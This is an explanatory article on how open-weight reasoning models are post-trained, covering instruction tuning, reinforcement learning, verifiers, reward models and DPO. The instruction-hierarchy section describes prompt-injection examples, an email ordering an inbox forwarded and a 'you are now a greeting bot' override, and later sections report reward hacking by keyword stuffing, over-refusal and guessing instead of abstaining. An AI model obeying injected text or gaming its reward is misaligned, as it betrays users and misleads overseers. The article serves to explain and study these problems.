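# How open-weight reasoning models are trained: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and what the public documents say

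## Base models, post-training and open-weight releases

An open-weight reasoning model is a large language model whose parameters anyone can download and which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input, and the largest current models have trillions of them. Developers set these numbers in two phases. They first pretrain the model on a vast collection of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model that can continue text. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and operate other software.

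### What a base model does

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of one-token predictions, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes in this form:

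P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to real text. At each position, the penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

This loss does not measure whether the model does what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token of a webpage and that of doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity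 and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how a random webpage would continue.

Lambert gives a real example of how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his terms in two sentences, then stopped.

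### One prompt, three models

An invented example shows the difference between the three kinds of model. The prompt is "What is 17 × 24?"

Given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", a base model may well continue with "What is 18 × 24? What is 19 × 24?", since the prompt looks like a line from a worksheet. In Lambert's example, a base model follows a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. A base model may also produce 408 if the text so far looks more like an answer key. An instruction-tuned model, which has trained on many example prompts with their answers, writes "17 × 24 = 408" and stops.

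A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it writes the answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the sum is 408, then check that 408 divided by 24 is 17. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so a written intermediate result becomes an input to later steps. The template in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. On hard problems the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. In one printed example, an equation with nested square roots, the model stops in the middle of its algebra and starts again from the original equation. Some models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has low, medium and max levels of reasoning effort (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

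The model could also use a calculator for the multiplication by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names an outside program and its input. The surrounding software runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate finished answers, while reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces itself. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy, including the reasoning, tool calls and final answer. The reward is the rollout's numerical score. In the example above, it is 1 if the answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts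 less probable.

Lambert notes two ways that training a language model differs from the reinforcement learning in older textbooks, such as teaching a program to balance a pole on a cart. In the textbook examples, the policy starts out random and usually gets a reward at every step. A language model starts with most of its abilities in place and typically gets a single score for a whole response. Optimizing it hard enough for reward can move it away from the starting model and erode abilities it already had, such as writing sensible prose.

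Developers measure the drift with the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between two next tokens, and the policy after some training gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the policy from the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. A common training objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a constant that the developer chooses. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

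### The usual order of training

Instruction tuning follows pretraining, which many teams finish on a smaller set of better text. Most teams then train on preferences, which are pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers tends to come next, followed by final tests and release. In practice, teams repeat and reorder these steps, and the recipes have grown longer. The recipes below are from Lambert, and the InstructGPT prompt counts are from Ouyang and colleagues.

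| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts; a reward model from rankings on 33,000; reinforcement learning on 31,000 |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | Instruction tuning on about 1 million examples; preference training on about 1 million pairs; reinforcement learning on about 10,000 checkable prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Instruction tuning on reasoning examples; reinforcement learning; a second instruction tuning on about 800,000 samples; more reinforcement learning |
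| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | General instruction tuning; separate training of specialist models; a final stage that merges the specialists into one |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released two versions of its small model OLMoE that differ almost entirely in post-training, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert takes this as support for the view that post-training mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. OpenAI took the same view of InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), arguing that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could not have taught the model much.

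Reinforcement learning no longer always takes much less GPU time than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US startup Reflection AI pretrained Beam, its 2026 model, in under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore took over 1.7 times as much GPU time as pretraining. GPU time is a rough proxy for compute, because chips do much less arithmetic per hour when they generate rollouts than when they pretrain. Still, Beam's reinforcement learning budget was too large to support the argument that post-training has no room to teach anything new. Lambert now limits the view that post-training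 draws out what the base model already learned to lighter recipes.

### Kinds of openness

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, read the probability it gives to any token, and train it further. Amazon (2026), which published the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, says its customers want to use their own hardware and customize a model with their own data. Developers also have reasons to publish weights, since their own computing capacity may be limited. Moonshot ran short of capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Public weights let a model spread well beyond its developer's own machines, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

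With the weights alone, an outsider cannot tell which documents a model was trained on or whether they included benchmark questions, and cannot repeat the training run. That requires a fully open release, which adds the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Lambert's main example is Olmo 3 Think from Ai2, where he worked on the Olmo models. It comes with data and checkpoints for each stage, so an outsider can rerun a stage with one thing changed, or search the data for benchmark questions.

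The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, approved a definition of open source AI in 2024. It requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To secure them, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to weights released on their own, so weights without the training code and data information are not open source by this definition, however permissive the license. InfoQ (2024) noted that the definition does not prescribe a legal mechanism, because the copyright status of data and parameters is still unsettled.

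The Open Source Initiative's definition does not always require developers to share their training data. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, they must share the data they legally can, but a detailed description is enough for the rest, such as patient records. Critics reply that without all the data, nobody can reproduce the system or fully inspect it. The OSI answers that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The critics have a point about reproduction, and the OSI acknowledges that its definition makes reproduction possible but does not require it.

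A model can be fully open and still fail the OSI's test, for instance if its license forbids certain uses. A hospital's model trained on patient records could pass even if the records stay private. When volunteers tried out the draft definition on models, OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, some because of missing components and some because of their legal terms. The OSI treats these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify models.

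### A short history

In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, for which 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same year, researchers found that adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt led models to write out intermediate steps and solve more problems, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which was trained to reason in steps without such a prompt, but did not release the weights or most of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper on how reinforcement learning had produced its long reasoning, and other developers soon built on the method.

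### Who releases open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, with Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's V4 series, Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. In France, Mistral's current model is Large 4. American models include Reflection's Beam, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Amazon's Ergo, and Nvidia and Meta also publish the weights of some of their models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of these models. Moonshot released its weights on November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as Kimi K3 with further post-training.

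How open-weight models compare with closed ones depends on the task. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, higher than every closed model listed. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, it scores 35.7, compared with 70.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, so it is fairer to compare models by their lag on release day, which was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group,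 uses its own index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka notes that the labs behind the closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

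## Instruction tuning: learning from example answers

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of prompts and answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to behavior cloning, an older technique in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions. A known weakness of behavior cloning is that the recordings don't show how to recover from mistakes the expert didn't make, so one error by the program can lead to another.

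### From a conversation to a loss

A team collects prompts and an answer to each. A program then puts every conversation into the chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. For "What is 17 × 24?", the formatted text would be a user marker, the question, an end marker, an assistant marker, the answer "17 × 24 = 408" and another end marker. The model learns to produce that last marker too, which is why an instruction-tuned model stops when it has answered.

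Templates for reasoning models include more information than this. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each message has a role, such as system, developer or user, and the model's own messages also have a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the text shown to the user. In a long conversation, the software should delete the reasoning from earlier turns before the model writes the next one.

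Next, the program masks the prompt. The model still reads the prompt, but only the answer tokens count toward the loss, because the aim is to answer questions and not to write them. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_θ is the model with weights θ. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the same formula without the division by T.

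Suppose an example answer has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, with a mean of about 0.34. The losses sum to 1.022, which is the negative logarithm of 0.36, the probability of the whole answer (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Training raises the score of each token in the example in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.5 for the first token and 0.1 for the last. It therefore raises the scores of unlikely tokens most, even when they are unlikely because the example is wrong.

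How a team averages the loss also matters. If a batch contains the three-token answer and a 300-token answer whose mean loss is 0.10, averaging the two answers' means gives 0.22, while averaging over all 303 tokens gives 0.10. The first method gives each token in the short answer 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. Ai2 had a related problem with Tülu 3 because its software averaged the loss separately over small pieces of a batch, so Ai2 switched to summing the loss.

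### Who writes the answers

Human writers can demonstrate behavior that no existing model has, and they can follow a written policy on tone or on what to refuse. They are slow and expensive, but a team may not need many examples. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on 1,000 varied, high-quality pairs followed instructions nearly as well as much larger models. People are a weaker source of long reasoning because few write down every step and failed attempt. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model made better training data than reasoning written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

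A stronger model can write thousands of full solutions for a weaker one to train on. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solve math problems and kept 20,480 solutions with correct answers. Training on these raised the smaller Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, from 14.7% to 66.0%. Training the same model on NuminaMath, an existing collection of lower-quality solutions, left its AIME score at 14.0% and cut its score on a coding benchmark from 37.5% to 20.4%. However, a stronger model's answers may look nothing like what the model being trained would write, and Yu and colleagues warn that fitting such text can damage abilities it already has.

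The remaining option is rejection sampling, which means sampling several of the model's own answers to each problem, discarding the incorrect ones and training the model on the rest. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 16 samples include a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. At a success rate of 1%, the probability is only 15% with 16 samples and 72% with 128. The resulting dataset therefore overrepresents problems the model could already solve. To include more of the harder problems, some teams show the model a reference answer and have it rewrite the solution in its own words. Checking only the final answer also keeps solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning.

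*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these sources on Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model. One set of correct math solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and the other from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | ACPBench (planning) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) |
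|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on the RL-tuned copy's answers | 13.8 | 58.0 | 33.8 | 19.4 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 13.9 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| SFT on 70% copy, 30% Qwen3-14B | 13.4 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 21.3 |

The source of the example answers made little difference to math scores. Averaged over twelve benchmarks outside math, training on the copy's answers gave higher scores than training on the stronger model's, and the 70/30 mix gave the highest. Some of that gap may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so blind guessing would score about 10, and a score of 1.1 suggests that the model was putting its answers in a form the grading program could not read.

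### Tülu 3's data mix

Few developers publish their instruction data, so Ai2's Tülu 3, from 2024, is still useful as a worked case. Its mix has 939,344 examples.

| Kind of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Code | 142,275 | 15% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and appropriate refusal | 110,983 | 12% |
| Question answering, science and tables | 104,982 | 11% |
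| Languages other than English | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instructions, such as word limits | 29,980 | 3% |

About 285,000 of these are "persona" examples. To make them, Ai2 gave a language model a short description of an invented person and had it write a problem that person might pose. This produces more varied problems than repeatedly asking for "a math problem".

Ai2 then removed one part of the mix at a time and retrained the version with 8 billion parameters. In this mix, each kind of data mainly improved the skill it resembled. With the full mix, the model averaged 60.1 over twelve scores. Without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores barely moved. Without the math data, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the persona examples cut IFEval, a test of precise instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. Removing 100,000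 real conversations between users and GPT-4 mainly affected AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, which fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

### Kimi K2.5: visual skills from text

Moonshot AI had a different experience with Kimi K2.5, which reads images as well as text. A base model trained on both does not use tools to examine a picture on its own, so reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to build on. The usual fix is to show the model worked examples in which someone crops, rotates or flips an image to reach an answer.

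Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes instruction tuning on text alone. The model handled images by writing Python code, for instance to turn a picture into black and white and estimate an object's size from the pixels. Text-only tuning was enough to get the model to use visual tools, and this ability carried over to finding and counting objects and reading text in images. Adding visual examples designed by people hurt generalization.

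The Kimi Team gives no scores for that comparison, which it calls preliminary, and it suspects that its visual examples were not good enough. The result is stronger evidence against narrow visual examples than against visual examples in general. It probably also depends on the earlier training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, from which the model could learn how the two relate. After the text-only stage, the model sometimes ignored the image, so Moonshot used reinforcement learning on tasks that could not be solved without it.

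### Whose instructions come first

A deployed model receives text from several parties at once. The developer of an email assistant writes the system message, a user types a request, and a tool returns the contents of an email. If that email contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model should treat the order as text to report on rather than follow. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and only through training does it learn to use the role markers to treat each party's text differently.

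Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built training examples for this purpose in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels, for example one in the system message and another in the user's message. The target was the answer to the whole request, so the model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher ones.

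When instructions conflicted, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message is an instruction to list the main verbs in a text, and the text includes a claim that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer is the list of verbs. To produce such answers, they gave a model an extra message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where it followed those instructions anyway, then trained on the rest without the extra message.

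They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples with both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Defense against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the i-th rank, then

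Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format), the developer requires the word "kiwi" and the user asks for plain prose. B₁ is the set of all valid JSON responses, and B₂ is the set of those that contain "kiwi". No response in B₂ is plain prose, so the user's request has no effect and B₃ equals B₂.

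Guo and colleagues teach this rule with reinforcement learning. A short program can grade the tasks, and a second model generates the conflicting messages. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Adding levels increases the number of possible conflicts the training data must cover, since k levels form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which form ten pairs. The template also limits what a developer can change later. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the role labels and therefore the number of levels.

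### Does supervised tuning only memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became a slogan in the field, tested how well models handled rules that changed after training. In one test, a model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was larger in a navigation task, where the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised tuning lowered it to 1.3%. Chu and colleagues still ran supervised tuning before reinforcement learning, because the model's output format was too unstable without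 it.

The fall to 1.3% looks more like a model still answering in the old vocabulary than a lost skill. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their model learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and failed when the prompt asked for numbers instead. When they kept that prompt but scored the old words as correct, success returned to nearly its original level. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. Replacing the command names with random words in each training example, and defining those words in the prompt, largely fixed the problem.

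Varied prompts were not enough for harder puzzles. Models trained on answers alone did badly on larger grids and extra boxes, but when the examples also included written reasoning, the models matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

Length of training is another reason for the disagreement. Ren and colleagues reproduced the poor transfer by training on math for one pass through the data. Over eight passes, scores outside math first dipped, then recovered and mostly ended above the starting point. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the same number of training steps, repetition helped more than variety. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on that benchmark, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Smaller models gained little and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its substance.

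Hou and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of data. Earlier comparisons often used one correct answer per problem for supervised tuning but eight attempts per problem for reinforcement learning. Matching the number of correct attempts, about 39,000, closed most of the gap between the two methods. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest, perhaps because a failed solution still contains many sound steps. Rejection sampling would have discarded those incorrect attempts and lost their benefit.

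These results weaken the slogan, but they don't show that a team can skip reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' best mix, 90% of the data came from the copy already trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Supervised tuning can evidently pass on what a model has learned through reinforcement learning. The random-word experiment is cleaner evidence against the slogan, because an ordinary search program supplied the moves. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) still treats the gap in generalization as well documented and asks what kind of knowledge models acquire from supervised tuning.

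There is also a mathematical reason why supervised tuning pulls a model further from where it started. Jiang and colleagues show that its update equals a reinforcement learning update in which the reward is 1/π(y|x), the inverse of the answer's probability, when the model samples exactly the example answer, and zero otherwise. An answer with probability 0.36 gets a reward of 2.8, and one with probability 0.001 gets 1,000. The pull is strongest toward answers least like the model's own, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding that data from a model's close relative can work better than data from a stronger but unrelated model. One proposed correction multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token.

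### Failures and their signs

Instruction tuning trains the model to give the example answer whether or not it knew the facts in it. Suppose an example gives the founding year of an obscure library, and the model assigns that year a probability of 0.001. The loss on the year is 6.9, so training pushes the model hard toward it. After many such examples, the model may learn to supply a specific year whenever a question asks for one. Teams can guard against this by testing the model first and writing "I don't know" as the example answer to questions it keeps getting wrong.

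A model's guesses tend to vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, asked gpt-oss-20b 160 times to list one family of its tools. It named more than 170 different tools, most of them in under 2% of replies. Three of the four tools it really used appeared in 28% to 44% of replies, but the fourth appeared in only 2.5%, so a tool's rarity suggests that the model guessed it but doesn't prove it.

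Safety and hierarchy training often makes models refuse harmless requests, and Wallace and colleagues saw this in their own models. Guo and colleagues explain it as a shortcut, since a model can pass many tests by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". To detect this, they change the higher-ranked message so that the request is allowed, then count the refusals. GPT-5-Mini passed 79% of these cases before training that included similar ones, and all of them afterward. The training did not reduce refusals on an outside test of the same kind, where the model's score went from 91% to 90%.

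Tuning can also make a model too compliant. After training on long math reasoning, Ren and colleagues' models answered harmful requests more often, sometimes justifying the answer in their reasoning as educational. The increase was much smaller when the models were trained on the same examples without the reasoning.

A template mismatch can make a model look weak. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. In the leaderboard's logs, Mavrin found 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the model had evidently used in training but that was not defined there. OpenAI warns in its format guide that the gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the harmony format, but most software converts their messages to another format. Mavrin wrote a program that used harmony directly and supplied the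 tools the model expected. The smaller gpt-oss-20b then scored 60.4%, compared with the published 60.7%. Mavrin changed the format and the tools together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

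## Choosing the reward: checkers, reward models and rubrics

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including bad answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. Teams therefore score answers with a program wherever one can tell success from failure, and use human preferences or a judging model for the rest.

### Answers a program can check

A verifier is a program that scores a rollout by checking it. For a math problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. For a coding problem, it runs unit tests, which try the model's code on inputs with known outputs. A format check tests whether the rollout follows a required layout, such as the tags in DeepSeek-R1's template, partly so that the verifier can find the final answer.

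*Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ai2 kept the usual objective for training on human preferences but replaced the reward model with a checking function. Others had already done this for math, but Ai2 made it a stage in a general recipe, after preference training, and used it to train models to follow precise instructions as well as to do math.

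The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *DéjàQ* (2026), a method for generating training problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) also allows for intermediate scores. With ten unit tests, for example, a team could give 1 only when all ten pass, or 0.1 for each test passed. Partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from, but it also rewards bad code. A function that always returns an empty list might pass two of the ten tests and earn 0.2.

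Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes where such tasks come from. For software engineering, the team collected bug reports and code changes from GitHub, along with tests it could run. For math and logic, it measured how often the instruction-tuned model solved each problem and kept the moderately difficult ones. If the model always or never solves a problem, every rollout gets the same score, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

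Verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. One that compares text will reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2, and training then discourages correct reasoning. Comparing values instead prevents most of these errors. Wrongly accepted answers do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. If the model solves 80% of the problems, only about 1% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, but if it solves 10%, the share is 31%.

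Training with a perfect verifier can still teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists poor calibration and less willingness to abstain among the side effects of RLVR. With a reward of 1 or 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model maximizes its reward by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining still scores 0, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1.

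### Instructions a program can check

A short program can also check whether a reply stays under 100 words or contains a required keyword. IFEval, the best-known test of how well models follow such instructions, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). The list of types is short and public, so developers can train on the same ones.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second test, IFBench, to see whether the skill carries over to new constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

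Part of that gap may reflect difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues looked for challenging constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Adding IFEval's own constraints to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made little difference on IFBench. In another experiment, they kept the same constraints but changed the numbers between training and testing, for instance from limits of 20 to 40 sentences to limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Training with up to five or six constraints in one prompt also helped on both IFEval and IFBench, although neither uses more than three at once.

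The same experiments produced a clear case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For one prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, in an answer with at least 972 words, several required keywords and six highlighted sections. The verifier checked only the constraints, and the model repeated the keywords in bold over and over without attempting the math.

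Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model, which scores the general quality of an answer. An answer that satisfied a constraint gained 1 point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 points otherwise. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
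| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost chat quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to under 5. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of rollouts per prompt, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference. Still, some of the verifier-only model's high score probably came from answers that neglected the user's actual request.

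Newer tests cover more of what users ask for. IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response, while *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints that apply to only part of it, as well as requirements about content.

### Reward models and DPO

No program can check whether a condolence letter is good. People struggle to score such letters consistently, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. A reward model turns those choices into scores. It is typically a language model modified to output a single number, r, for a prompt and answer.

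The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If one answer scores 1.0 higher, the predicted chance that the person will prefer it is 73%, and if it scores 2.0 higher, 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer scored 1.0 higher and 1.31 if it scored 1.0 lower. Only the gap between scores affects the prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Pyatkin and colleagues set their quality threshold at 7 because that was roughly their reward model's average score.

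A reward model also learns the raters' biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of the time. The formula then gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, so the policy can raise its reward on every prompt by padding its answers. Teams can counter this bias by matching the pairs for length before training the reward model. During Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task, and cut off and penalized any response that exceeded it.

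Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective "expected reward minus β times the KL divergence" has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

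r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

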